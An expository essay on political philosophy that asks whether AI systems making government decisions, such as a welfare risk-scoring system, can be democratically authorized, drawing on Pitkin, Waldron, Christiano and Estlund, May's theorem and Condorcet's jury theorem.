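# Democratic authorization and decisions made by AI systems

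## What democratic authorization is and where AI systems enter

In democratic authorization, people who each have an equal say grant a power to decide, directly or through representatives. They grant it directly in a referendum. Far more often, the power is passed on in steps. Voters elect a parliament, the parliament passes laws and keeps a government in office, ministers run departments, and officials in those departments decide who gets a passport, a building permit or a benefit. Each step is a delegation, which means giving a task or a power to someone who then acts in one's place, and together the steps form a chain of delegation.

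Governments now also give parts of this work to AI systems. Some advise officials, some decide cases themselves, and a few help choose policies or write rules. Software that no voter, and perhaps no minister, has examined may therefore determine what the state decides in the voters' name. Political philosophers, political scientists and constitutional lawyers have long argued over what connects an official's decision to the electorate, and their theories are the natural place to look for an answer to the same question about software.

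### A stopped payment

Suppose a parliament passes a Housing Support Act. Under the Act, tenants with a household income below a set level receive a monthly payment, and the welfare ministry may suspend a payment when it has reasonable grounds to think the tenant no longer qualifies. The ministry buys an AI system from a private company. The system compares each claim with past claims, gives it a risk score from 0 to 100, and suspends payment on every claim that scores above 80. It suspends the payment of a tenant who meets all the conditions.

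From the voters to this claimant, the links run as follows:

1. Voters elect the members of parliament, and every vote counts the same.
2. Parliament passes the Act and supports a prime minister and cabinet.
3. Within the cabinet, one minister takes charge of welfare.
4. The minister hands the daily work to civil servants, who choose the system and sign the contract.
5. The company's engineers select the past cases from which the system learns. They, or the civil servants, fix the cut-off at 80.
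6. The system scores the claim and suspends the payment.

The first four links are standard. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparative study of 17 West European countries, follows the same four stages. Links five and six are new, and German constitutional law helps show what is odd about them. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains that, under German law, every act of government should ideally trace back to the people in both its content and its personnel. For content, a statute must explicitly permit any interference with freedom or property. For personnel, the official who acts must hold office through a decision that traces back, through the government, to parliament.

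In the example, the line of content holds, though "reasonable grounds" gives only weak support for a score of 80. The line of persons ends with the civil servant who signed the contract, because nobody appointed the system to anything and the engineers hold no public office. This does not necessarily prevent authorization. German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise public powers, but according to Engel it requires an explicit justification, such as the body's superior expertise.

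### Legitimacy, authority and accountability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its people believed in it. Most philosophers use the word to mean that the exercise of political power is morally justified, whatever people believe. The word has this moral sense here unless otherwise noted.

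Authority is the standing to make decisions that others have a duty to respect. A ministry whose letters everybody obeys has effective authority, but it has legitimate authority only if it holds the right it claims. A decision with authority can still be a mistake. If the suspension has authority, the claimant should treat it as settling her case for now and take her complaint to the appeal tribunal, even though she is right and the ministry is wrong. (Some philosophers argue that power can be legitimate without creating a duty to obey.) Philosophers also dispute why a majority vote should give a parliament this standing, and Waldron, Christiano and Estlund offer different answers.

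In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished authorization, which comes before a representative acts, from accountability, which comes after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes authorization as the process by which a representative obtains an office or position, and accountability as either the ability of the represented to punish the representative afterwards or the representative's responsiveness to them. Neither idea includes a standard for doing the job well. Authorization settles only whether someone rightly holds the position, so a bad minister may still hold office rightly.

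Authorization and accountability are easy to confuse at elections, because the same vote judges the old government and installs the next one. Further down the chain, one can exist without the other. The ministry in the example would have authorization without accountability if it had valid statutory power to suspend payments but no tribunal existed to hear complaints. The company would have accountability without authorization if it faced heavy contractual penalties for its errors but nobody with the power to do so had ever let it decide what counts as a risky claim.

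Accountability also has two parts, which the political theorist Jane Mansbridge separates into giving an account of what one did and why, and facing a sanction for doing it badly. AI systems fit neither part well. A language model can produce a fluent explanation on request, but the explanation may not reflect the real basis of the decision, a problem that Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. Nor does a system have a seat or salary to lose, and if the ministry switches it off, the ministry takes back a power but punishes nobody. People therefore have to answer for the system's decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) tests accountability using three criteria from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which are information, debate and judgment. In the claimant's case, the test is whether a tribunal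 can find out how the score arose, question the ministry about it, and order the payment restored. The same paper counts accountability as strained when the information depends on self-reporting, as it would if only the company could explain the score.

Political scientists have another pair of terms for the sources of legitimacy, which Engel traces to Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy comes from participation: the people who hold power received it from the electorate. Output legitimacy comes from results, and defenders of the European Union relied on it because the Union's link to voters ran partly through national governments. A ministry that defends its AI system by pointing to faster payments and less fraud is making an output argument. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the procedure between input and output. These are claims about what people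 accept, so researchers can test them. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money and owed a 30% tax, which went to organizations from a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which organizations received it. The more influence they were offered, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most also believed, correctly, that other participants would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable, and Engel and his co-authors concluded that people wanted input mainly as a way to get the output. If that holds outside the laboratory, voters may tolerate a good deal of automation while it works, but that would not mean they had authorized it.

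### The question that accuracy does not answer

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions routinely make this kind of mistake. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who holds power, how they exercise it, and what they use it for. Authorization concerns who holds power, while accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how it is exercised. They give the example of a friend who manages money badly. Even if you would invest her savings far better than she does and treat her fairly throughout, you would have no right to take over her bank account. By the same reasoning, even if a system never suspended a payment wrongly, that would not explain why this company's software gets to decide.

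The other confusion they find is with public acceptance. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to give automated systems unearned trust, because the systems look objective, people stop questioning services they use every day, and suppliers often keep the workings secret.

Stone and Mittelstadt critically read selected works but made no systematic count, so their evidence does not show how common these confusions are. Their criticism also fits some of the works better than others. They concede that Wang and colleagues treat accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary for legitimacy but never as sufficient. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron seem a doubtful target too. They argue that administrative agencies received their powers because of their expertise and efficiency, and that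 agencies undercut those grounds when they rely on systems they do not understand. That sounds like an argument about whether agencies still meet the terms on which they were given power, which is close to a question about who may decide. The criticism applies better to proposals such as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* accepts that accuracy is not enough and proposes that agencies add reason-giving, participation and review, but on Stone and Mittelstadt's scheme those are mostly further improvements in how decisions are made.

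They then apply the main theories of state legitimacy to automated systems and find that the theories fit poorly. Consent requires information and a real alternative. The claimant has neither, since she cannot see how the system works and there is only one welfare ministry. Public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that power needs a justification no reasonable person would reject, works best for the basic terms of a constitution. It gives little help in deciding whether a cut-off should be 80. With a lower cut-off, the system catches more overpayments but also stops the rent money of more honest tenants, and reasonable people will weigh those harms differently.

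The later part of *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* is cautiously hopeful about one theory of legitimacy, democratic authorization, although the abstract calls the prevailing understanding of legitimacy ill-suited to automated systems. The theory requires equal influence over who decides and within what limits, but not agreement on the right answer. Voters also don't need to settle technical details. A parliament authorizes insurance companies and forbids them to discriminate without setting individual premiums. It could likewise authorize AI systems, set guidelines for them, and leave the engineering to experts. Real democracies fall short of equal influence because wealthier and better-educated people have more of it. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees and that imperfect democratic authorization still confers some.

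One objection is that the ministry could suspend payments long before it bought any software, so perhaps nothing new needs authorizing. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued along these lines that using AI inside an already coercive system creates no new need for legitimation. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that automation often creates a new relation of power. When American courts began to use COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, in pretrial detention decisions, its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state. In the welfare case, the answer depends on link five. If the civil servants chose the cut-off and the training cases, using discretion the Act already gave them, Himmelreich seems right. If the company chose them, a new party has power over the claimant, and it is hard to identify when anyone accountable to voters knowingly gave it that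 power.

### Four roles for a system

Much also depends on what the system does. Researchers often sort systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. This shows how much is left to people but not the level of the decision, and suspending one payment is a much smaller decision than setting how readily everybody's payments are suspended. Four roles cover both the part left to people and the level of the decision.

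As an **adviser**, the system shows its score to a caseworker, who decides. The chain is formally unchanged. But a caseworker with two hundred files may accept every score, in which case the system determines the content of each decision, and the decision is AI-executed even though a person signs it.

As a **decider of individual cases**, the system suspends the payment itself, as in the example. Some writers rule this role out for the gravest matters. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions, including those that touch fundamental rights, use coercive power or have irreversible consequences, for which a human with authority must take part in the act of deciding. The argument is that a system cannot bear responsibility, even if it decides well. In Pitkin's terms, this is an argument from accountability. One could reply that parliament might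 authorize the system and make the minister answer for every suspension, but it is unclear whether a minister can meaningfully answer for forty thousand of them.

A **chooser of policy** makes decisions that each apply to many people. For example, the ministry might tell the system to cut overpayments by a tenth and let it move the cut-off, or let it pick which districts get extra checks. The system is then making decisions that the law assigned to the minister.

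A **drafter of rules** writes the text of a regulation or a bill, such as an amendment to the Housing Support Act. The draft has no force until the minister signs it or parliament votes for it, so the formal authorization is complete. The system can influence the result only through choices of wording that nobody noticed. Engel expects human reviewers to catch a model's invented facts and worries more about its undisclosed moral leanings. He and his colleagues gave four leading language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person dies to save five. In two of the versions, one model was far more reluctant than the other three to sacrifice the one person.

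One product can fill several roles. If the system in the example adjusts its own cut-off every month, it sets policy as well as deciding cases, and the contract may not distinguish between the two roles.

### Programs, trained models and agents

The label "AI" covers machines that work in very different ways. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited research on AI in government and found that 41% of the papers drew conclusions broader than the systems they studied could support. The review uses five categories, but three broad kinds matter most for the chain of delegation.

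In a **rule-based program**, people write the rules in code, such as "stop the payment if income exceeds the limit." Benefit systems in Florida, Texas and California work like this. Their failures typically came from programmers coding a rule wrongly or from policy changing as it was translated into software. An official can, at least in principle, compare each line with the statute, but the result can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months without work, which may disadvantage women on maternity leave although it never mentions them.

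Engineers give a **trained model** past cases with known outcomes, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes well, so nobody writes its decision rule directly. Auditors can still read the rule if the model is simple. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using a statistical formula in which an auditor can see how much each factor counts. Auditors can't read large neural networks this way, so they have to test them from outside by varying the inputs and watching the results. Governments are further removed from how language models are made, because an outside company usually trains them on general text before any government adapts them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly told businesses that they could take a share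 of their workers' tips.

An **AI agent** is usually a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases, e-mail and payment systems. An agent told to reduce overpayments might look up the claimant's tax record, write to her landlord, read the reply, suspend the payment and send her a letter. There may be no single moment that stands out as the decision, so Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight has to take place while the agent is running.

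These differences change what a parliament or ministry can know when it grants authority. With a rule-based program, it can approve the rule. With a trained model, it approves a purpose, a body of past cases and perhaps a set of test results. With an agent, it approves a goal and a list of permissions, and finds out afterwards how the agent treated the claimant by reading the log.

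## Equal say as the source of authority: Waldron and Christiano

A parliament can give an AI system authority only if the parliament has authority itself. Parliaments decide by majority vote, so some people lose, and they may have had good arguments. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron and the philosopher Thomas Christiano both think the losers should usually accept the result because they had an equal say in it. Their arguments for this view differ, and the difference matters when a majority votes to give away some of its power.

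### Waldron's argument

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, defends elected legislatures against courts that strike down their laws. He writes about disputes over rights, where mistakes do the most damage, but his reasoning applies at least as well to taxes. It has four steps:

1. People need a common decision. They can disagree forever about the meaning of *Hamlet*, because nobody has to act on the answer. The tax office, on the other hand, has to collect some definite amount.
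2. They disagree in good faith. The questions are hard, and careful people who take one another's rights seriously still come to different answers. There may well be a right answer, but nobody can prove it in a way that others could not reasonably deny.
3. They have no agreed method for settling the matter. "The law stands unless it violates rights" sounds like a method, but people disagree about which laws violate rights, so it restarts the argument. The defenders of a method need reasons that people on both sides could accept.
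4. Majority voting gives each opinion as much weight as it can have while every other opinion has the same weight. People on both sides can see the fairness of that.

In his earlier book *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron calls the combination of disagreement and the need to act together "the circumstances of politics."

Like Stone and Mittelstadt, Waldron separates the question of who should decide from how good the decision is. He holds that the right to vote gives people a claim to take part even if someone else would decide better.

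A citizen who opposed the Housing Support Act can ask why a few hundred members of parliament get to decide this for her, and why the members who agreed with her did not count for more. Waldron's answer to the first question is that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the members. His answer to the second is that giving her side more weight would have meant giving the other side less. Majority voting in elections and again in parliament approximates a majority vote of all citizens, though sometimes very roughly. With five districts of nine voters each, 15 of the 45 voters can elect three of the five members. Waldron asks only for reasonable fairness and expects citizens to keep repairing the system.

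Waldron limits his argument to societies whose elections and legislatures work reasonably well and whose members mostly care about each other's rights. He also thinks majority voting suits general rules better than decisions about particular people. He credits the philosopher Ronald Dworkin with persuading him that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard, though they may vote on whether to draw straws. By the same reasoning, voters may set the tax schedule but should not decide the tax bill of one person they dislike.

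### May's theorem

The fourth step has a mathematical basis. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. Suppose the options are tax rates of 20% and 25%. Write +1 for a vote for 25%, −1 for a vote for 20%, and 0 for an abstention. A voting rule turns every possible list of votes into a win for 25%, a win for 20%, or a tie. Waldron, in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, names the conditions decisiveness, equality, neutrality and highest positive weight. In May's setting they amount to this:

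- **Decisiveness:** the rule gives one definite result for every list of votes, counting a tie as a result.
- **Equality:** if two voters exchange votes, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive weight:** if the result is a tie or a win for 25%, and one voter then moves towards 25% while nobody else moves, 25% wins.

The proof starts from equality, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal and everyone switches sides, they are still equal, so neutrality allows only a tie. If 25% has more votes, the result would be a tie if its surplus supporters abstained. If they then voted one by one, positive weight means that the first vote would break the tie in favor of 25% and the rest could not undo the win. The same argument works for 20%.

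A two-thirds requirement treats voters identically but fails to treat outcomes identically, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains. Suppose raising a rate from 20% to 25% requires the support of two thirds of 100 members. If 60 favor the increase and 40 oppose it, the rate stays at 20%. If all 100 switch sides, the rate still stays at 20%.

The theorem therefore shows that anyone who accepts the four conditions must use majority rule, but it gives no reason to accept them. For citizens, the reason is that each has a moral claim to count as an equal. The American Supreme Court also decides by majority, sometimes by five votes to four, but Waldron could find no comparably strong reason for counting the justices equally, because they don't represent anybody in the way that legislators do. It seems to follow that if a ministry ran nine AI models and adopted whatever a majority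 of them recommended, the vote would make the decision no fairer, though it might make it more accurate.

The theorem also covers only two options. With three, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one third of voters rank three tax plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whoever decides which two plans go to the final vote can decide the winner. The theorem does not restrict what people vote about either, so a vote to abolish voting can satisfy all four conditions.

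### Christiano's argument from public equality

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, a reply to critics, Christiano (2015) begins by arguing that people need a state to establish justice, keep them safe and provide public goods. Everybody's interests matter equally when it does these things. But people judge justice and the common good badly. They know their own lives best, so they tend, often without noticing, to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves.

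This bias makes it risky to leave decisions to other people, even well-meaning ones. Christiano says that each person has an interest in correcting for others' bias, in feeling at home in their society, and in having others recognize them as an equal. A government must therefore treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, a requirement Christiano calls public equality.

The results of policy usually can't provide that assurance. A landlord and a tenant who disagree about what makes housing policy fair will also disagree about whether the Housing Support Act treats them as equals. But both can see that they each have one vote. Christiano concludes that when people disagree this much, only democracy makes collective decisions in a way that publicly treats everyone as an equal.

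A duty to obey follows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* summarizes the argument, a citizen who refuses to pay a tax because she thinks it unjust claims a greater right than her neighbours to decide how they all live. By doing so, she treats them as inferiors, even if she is right about the tax.

The same principle sets what Christiano calls internal limits on a majority's authority. Democratic rights, basic liberal rights such as free expression, and a minimum income are public ways of treating people as equals, so a majority that takes them away undermines the basis of its own authority. A citizen may have a reason to obey a majority that votes for an unjust war, along with a stronger reason not to, but the reason to obey mostly disappears when the majority votes to silence a religious group.

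### Why neither is simply a pure proceduralist

Pure proceduralism is the view that a decision binds because the procedure was fair, whether or not the result is right. Waldron and Christiano both qualify this view, but they accept something close to it for ordinary disagreements, since both think a wrong decision can bind the people who voted against it.

Waldron describes democracy as "something like imperfect procedural justice," a term from John Rawls for procedures whose results people must also judge on their merits. He points out that democracies exclude children from voting and often require two chambers to agree, partly to get better results. He says that if courts were clearly better than legislatures at working out what rights people have, that would weigh very heavily in the courts' favour, but he doesn't believe they are.

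Christiano says his view has nothing to do with pure procedural justice and that the philosopher David Estlund was wrong to call him a fair proceduralist. In Christiano's account, citizens vote to pursue what they believe is just and deliberate to understand justice better. Equality constrains how they do both. He judges a decision by its content when basic rights are at stake.

### Four objections

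Estlund's best-known challenge to theories like these is that a coin toss is also fair. It's quick, always gives an answer, and favours nobody. Waldron rejects the usual defence of majority voting, that it's efficient, because a coin toss is more efficient. His answer is that a coin toss gives people's opinions no weight. If 90% of voters want the lower tax rate, that rate still has only an even chance of being chosen. A coin toss is also less stable, since a second toss may reverse the first, whereas a majority usually lasts for a while but not forever.

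Lottery voting is a harder case. Everyone votes, and then an official draws one ballot at random and follows it. Opinions now have weight, and everyone has the same chance of deciding. Waldron replies in a footnote that majority voting gives each vote more weight. With 101 voters who are each equally likely to vote either way, a given voter breaks a tie among the rest about 8% of the time under majority rule. In the lottery, the official draws her ballot just under 1% of the time. But if 70 of the other voters always vote against her, her vote never decides anything under majority rule, while her chance in the lottery stays the same. Waldron's reply is therefore weakest for people who always lose. Estlund instead argues from the coin example that authority also needs a procedure that does better than chance.

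Christiano raises another objection to Waldron. If people disagree about everything, they will also disagree about majority voting, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on, so they might as well take a stand on the original issue. Waldron answers that Christiano never showed that this regress does any harm. People have to choose some procedure, and considerations such as fairness and having a voice come up only when they ask how to choose. This reply shows that people can't avoid arguing about procedures, but not that they should choose majority voting. Christiano has a firmer basis for stopping the regress because he relies openly on a moral principle, public equality, but he has less to offer someone who rejects that principle.

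The third objection concerns permanent losers. A group with 30% of the votes that always faces a united 70% will lose every time, although each of its votes counts equally. Waldron separates the people who lost a vote from the people whose rights the vote was about. Many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them, so losing a vote on abortion does not by itself mean the winners have oppressed anyone. He worries when the two groups coincide, and he admits that his argument fails for minorities who are cut off from the rest of society and face deep prejudice. Courts might protect these minorities better, if the judges don't share the prejudice.

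Christiano goes further, because a majority can permanently outvote people it sincerely wants to treat well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of indigenous peoples within developed societies, who may never agree with the majority about what good treatment is. Christiano argues that if a society never lets such a group prevail, it publicly treats the group's members as inferiors, and its decisions lose authority over them. He wants institutions that let such groups win sometimes. His answer seems better, since the group's complaint doesn't depend on anyone's prejudice.

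Instrumentalists reject the whole approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson argues that one person may exercise power over another only if this protects the other person's interests or rights. If so, only results can justify any distribution of political power, including equal votes. Waldron replies that results matter a great deal but are not all that matters. For example, most people think a country should settle its own disputes, even if a former colonial power might settle them well.

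Christiano considers an autocrat who happens to produce just results. The autocrat's subjects disagree about justice and know that everyone's judgement is biased, so those without power have good reason to think that their interests count for less. Christiano makes the same argument against giving competent people extra votes, since people would disagree along partisan lines about who is competent. Arneson could answer that being wrongly governed is worse than feeling slighted. Christiano's argument is strongest where people can't agree on what good results are, as with tax rates. Economists can estimate how much revenue a rate will raise, but not how much a poor family's rent should count against a rich family's savings.

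### Three votes on the same tax system

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether an AI system should set income tax rates. The campaign is fair, everyone has one vote, and 60% vote yes. What follows is an inference from the premises of *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* and Christiano's reply to his critics, neither of which is about AI.

In one version, **the mandate ends after a year** unless the voters renew it. Waldron's premises mostly support this version. If a taxpayer who hates the new rates asks why this system sets them, her neighbours can answer that a majority chose it and that she can campaign to remove it within the year. They would find it harder to explain why people who share her view of the rates did not count for more, because nobody counted opinions about the rates. For Waldron, legitimacy is also partly comparative. He grants that Supreme Court justices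 have some democratic credentials, since elected politicians appoint them, but he finds those credentials hopelessly weak compared with a legislature's. The tax system would fall between the two. Voters can remove it every year, but they can't question it at a public meeting as they can a member of parliament. Its rates would have authority, though probably less than rates that parliament had debated and passed.

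Christiano's premises lead to a similar answer, with conditions. He thinks citizens must choose the aims, so the referendum would have to decide what the system should aim for as well as who does the calculating. And if the system's tax rates left poor families below the economic minimum, those rates would lose authority no matter how many people had voted for the system.

In another version, **the grant is permanent** and no later vote can end it. The referendum still meets all four of May's conditions on the day. Defenders of permanent commitments often cite Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Waldron accepts this reasoning only where people guard against a lapse, not where they might change their minds about a question on which reasonable people differ. A ban on tax cuts in the months before an election might qualify. A permanent transfer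 of the power to tax does not, because it also blocks a calm, well-informed change of mind twenty years later. By then, many taxpayers will have been too young to vote in the referendum, so nobody can justify its result to them by saying that they had an equal say.

Christiano's limits seem to give the same result, but less directly. He holds that a majority may not abolish the democratic rights of some members of society, whereas this referendum takes the same power from everyone. However, public equality requires an equal say in collective decisions, and the country still makes one about tax every year. Removing everyone's say arguably leaves them equal, but only in the sense that an autocrat's subjects are. The permanent grant would therefore lack authority over later taxpayers, at least on tax, even if every other law kept its force.

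In the last version, **parliament can legally end the arrangement but cannot do so in practice**. A simple majority may repeal it at any time, but the finance ministry has dismissed the staff who used to work out tax rates, the supplier owns the software, and a replacement would take eight years to build. Supporters will probably say that parliament's failure to repeal the law shows that voters are content. Waldron rejects a similar defence of courts, which holds that people consent to judges' interpretation of a bill of rights if nobody amends it. Amendments usually need more than a simple majority, so their absence proves little. The practical obstacles in the tax case have much the same effect as a two-thirds rule, because a bare majority can keep the system but replacing it takes a much larger and more patient one.

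Christiano has a more direct test. Officials and experts must pursue the citizens' aims, and a critic persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence that this is happening and the ability to respond when they lose that confidence. Here citizens can learn that the system is failing and vote out the government, but still have to pay the rates the system sets. In one respect, this version is arguably worse than the permanent grant, which at least lets people see that they have lost their say.

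Every government depends on some software that it could not replace quickly, so a practical obstacle to replacing a system can't by itself cancel authority. Neither philosopher says how large the obstacle must be to do so. One possible answer comes from Waldron's remark that people accept a defeat more easily if they may win next time. The losers still have something to win if a newly elected majority can replace the system before it faces the voters again, which it could not do if rebuilding took eight years and a term lasted four.

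## Reliable procedures as the source of authority: Estlund

Waldron and Christiano think a majority decision has authority mainly because people had an equal say in it. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2008) agrees that a wrong decision can bind the people who voted against it, but concludes from the example of the coin toss that fairness can't explain why. Estlund suggests that people want a procedure to take account of their opinions partly because they expect those opinions to reflect some intelligence.

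Estlund calls his theory epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). On this theory, a decision binds because it came from an acceptable procedure that tends to get things right, and it usually still binds when it is wrong.

### What the procedure has to be like

The theory assumes that some laws are more just than others, whatever anybody thinks of them. A procedure for making laws then has to meet three requirements:

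1. Every qualified point of view can accept the case for using it.
2. It does better than chance at producing just laws.
3. No other procedure that meets the first two requirements does clearly better.

Estlund calls a point of view "qualified" if an objection based on it can defeat a proposed justification of political power. If a man opposes equal suffrage because he thinks his race has a right to rule, his objection has no moral weight and can't defeat a justification. But a point of view doesn't have to be true to be qualified. Suppose Christianity is true, and a state makes Bible study compulsory for that reason. An atheist is then mistaken about God, but Estlund thinks her objection may still defeat the justification. Possible objections count as well as actual ones, so an opinion poll can't show that a procedure is acceptable to all qualified points of view.

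Doing better than chance is much easier. Suppose a parliament considers 100 bills, of which justice requires 20, permits 40 and forbids 40. If it passed 50 at random, it would on average pass 10 required bills, 20 optional ones and 20 forbidden ones. If it instead debates them and passes 12 required, 20 optional and 18 forbidden bills, it has beaten chance on both of the measures that matter most to Estlund. Required bills were more likely to pass than the average bill, and the bills that passed were more likely to be permissible than the average bill. Yet more than a third of the new laws are unjust, and on his theory many of those could also bind people.

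### Why a wrong verdict binds

Estlund's model for this is the criminal jury. If a jury acquits a man who committed a burglary, his neighbours may not lock him in a cellar, even if they know he did it. If it convicts an innocent woman, a jailer who believes her may not simply open her cell. Both verdicts are wrong but still have moral force. They would have little or none if the court had chosen them at random. Testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation make a jury better than chance at telling the guilty from the innocent, and the verdict gets its authority partly from that general ability. Estlund thinks an unjustly high tax can bind a taxpayer in the same way if the legislature passed it after proper debate.

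Democratic authority has limits, though Estlund doesn't say exactly where they lie. No vote could make it right to boil criminals in oil, and a majority can't rely on its authority to take away a minority's votes. The comparison with juries also makes authority depend on effort. Nobody would have much reason to respect the verdicts of jurors who paid no attention, and Estlund accepts that a democracy of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would have the same problem. He isn't sure that real voters are this bad, but he says that if they are, that is no reason to lower the standard.

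A jury's reliability doesn't by itself explain why people owe it obedience. Estlund explains this duty through what he calls normative consent. Suppose a friend who has helped you a great deal asks you to clean his garage under his direction, and it would be wrong to refuse. Estlund argues that you can't escape the duty to follow his directions by wrongly refusing. A society without public justice would be a humanitarian disaster, so anyone asked to accept the authority of a good enough jury system would be wrong to refuse. He makes the same argument for democracy. This is one of the more doubtful steps, because a wrongful refusal often still has force. As he admits, if you wrongly refuse to lend people your car, they still aren't allowed to take it. He answers that taking the car interferes with your property, whereas authority only places you under an obligation.

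### Knowing better and ruling

Estlund argues that the importance of reliability does not imply that the people who know best should rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. He grants that some people know better than others what justice requires, but they still need an answer to the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Whichever group is proposed as wiser, some qualified point of view will include doubts about its wisdom. Majority rule also places some people under others, but the winners can change between votes, whereas a ruling group of experts stands formally and permanently above everybody else. He thinks this further subjection needs a separate justification, and that doubts about who the experts are will defeat any such justification.

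Fabienne Peter responds to the coin toss objection without relying on correct results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her "pure epistemic proceduralism" holds that a decision is legitimate if it comes from democratic deliberation that is both politically and epistemically fair. This fairness depends partly on how inclusive the deliberation was, how thoroughly people criticized the factual claims behind each proposal, and whether anyone had unjustified privilege as a source of knowledge. A coin toss fails this standard because it doesn't draw on anyone's knowledge.

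Estlund's example of a student committee planning a high school prom is awkward for views of this kind. The students' discussions may teach them a lot about the arguments for each option without making the prom any better. What they learn has some value, but hardly enough to explain why a whole society should obey its laws. Peter's view has an advantage, however, when people can't agree on what would count as a correct result. Proof that an AI system made better laws than parliament would matter a great deal to Estlund, but on Peter's view it would not make the system's laws legitimate. Citizens could still bring the system's findings into their debates and criticize them like any other claim.

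### A majority against a more accurate system

Some defenders of democracy claim that majorities are extremely accurate. They rely on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. It applies when there are two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing the correct one. If that chance is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

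Suppose 1,001 people vote on which of two tax rates is more just, and each is right 51% of the time. On average, about 511 of them will choose correctly, roughly ten more than the 501 needed for a majority. But chance typically shifts that number by about 16 in either direction, so the majority is right only about 74% of the time. Estlund overstates the reliability of 1,000 such voters when he describes them as almost certain to be right. It would take about 4,100 of them to match an AI system that is right 90% of the time.

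A national electorate is much larger than that, so the theorem may favour the voters if they judge independently. But the number of independent judgements may be far smaller than the number of people. If ten million voters copy their opinions from 1,001 equally popular commentators, each of whom is right 51% of the time, the majority's reliability falls back to about 74%.

Estlund has other reasons for not resting his case on the theorem. Political choices often involve more than two options, and even if voters pick the better of the final two, the best one may have dropped out earlier. Voters also need to beat chance by a real margin, and he doubts that anyone is entitled to assume they beat it at all. People have systematic views, and a bad system can make them wrong repeatedly. In a racist society, most voters may do worse than a coin flip on questions about race. Adding more voters then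 makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 10,001 independent voters are each right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Estlund therefore makes a more modest claim, that people who think together about justice can do better than chance. This is enough for his theory, but it gives no obvious reason to prefer the majority's decision to that of a system that is right 90% of the time. If accuracy were all that mattered, the system should decide. Estlund can't rely on fairness to settle the matter either. His earlier essay, *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, required the procedure to be fair as well as reliable, but the book gives fairness little or no role. The acceptability requirement is therefore his only basis for denying authority to the more accurate system.

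### Could everyone accept a reliable machine?

Estlund doesn't rule out undemocratic procedures in advance, but he conjectures that none of them would be acceptable to every qualified point of view. His main targets are groups of people who claim to be wiser than others, so the conjecture might not hold for a machine with a public record.

Suppose the welfare ministry from the earlier example uses its system only to check whether a tenant's income exceeds the legal limit. It publishes 10,000 old claims with the tribunal's findings, and anyone may run the system on them. Newspapers and tenants' groups do so, and all find that it is right more often than the caseworkers. Rule by the wise fails because people can reasonably doubt who is wise, but here they can check how reliable the system is. Trusting it also doesn't require them to rank one class of citizens above another. If someone has seen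 the results and still insists that the caseworkers are more reliable, their doubt starts to look unreasonable.

The case against comes from Estlund's response to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education helps people rule wisely, but educated people may also share biases that do more harm than their education does good. Even if a government chose its educated voters so that every race, class and gender was proportionately represented, someone could still suspect them of a bias that no survey can detect or that nobody has thought of yet. Estlund doesn't think this suspicion is unreasonable enough to disqualify, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past.

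People can suspect a machine in the same way. A system may do well on 10,000 old claims but badly on a kind of claim not among them. People also chose those claims and decided which answers were right, so trusting the score means trusting those people too. If past tribunals were unfair to migrants, a system that agrees with the tribunals will score well and be unfair to migrants.

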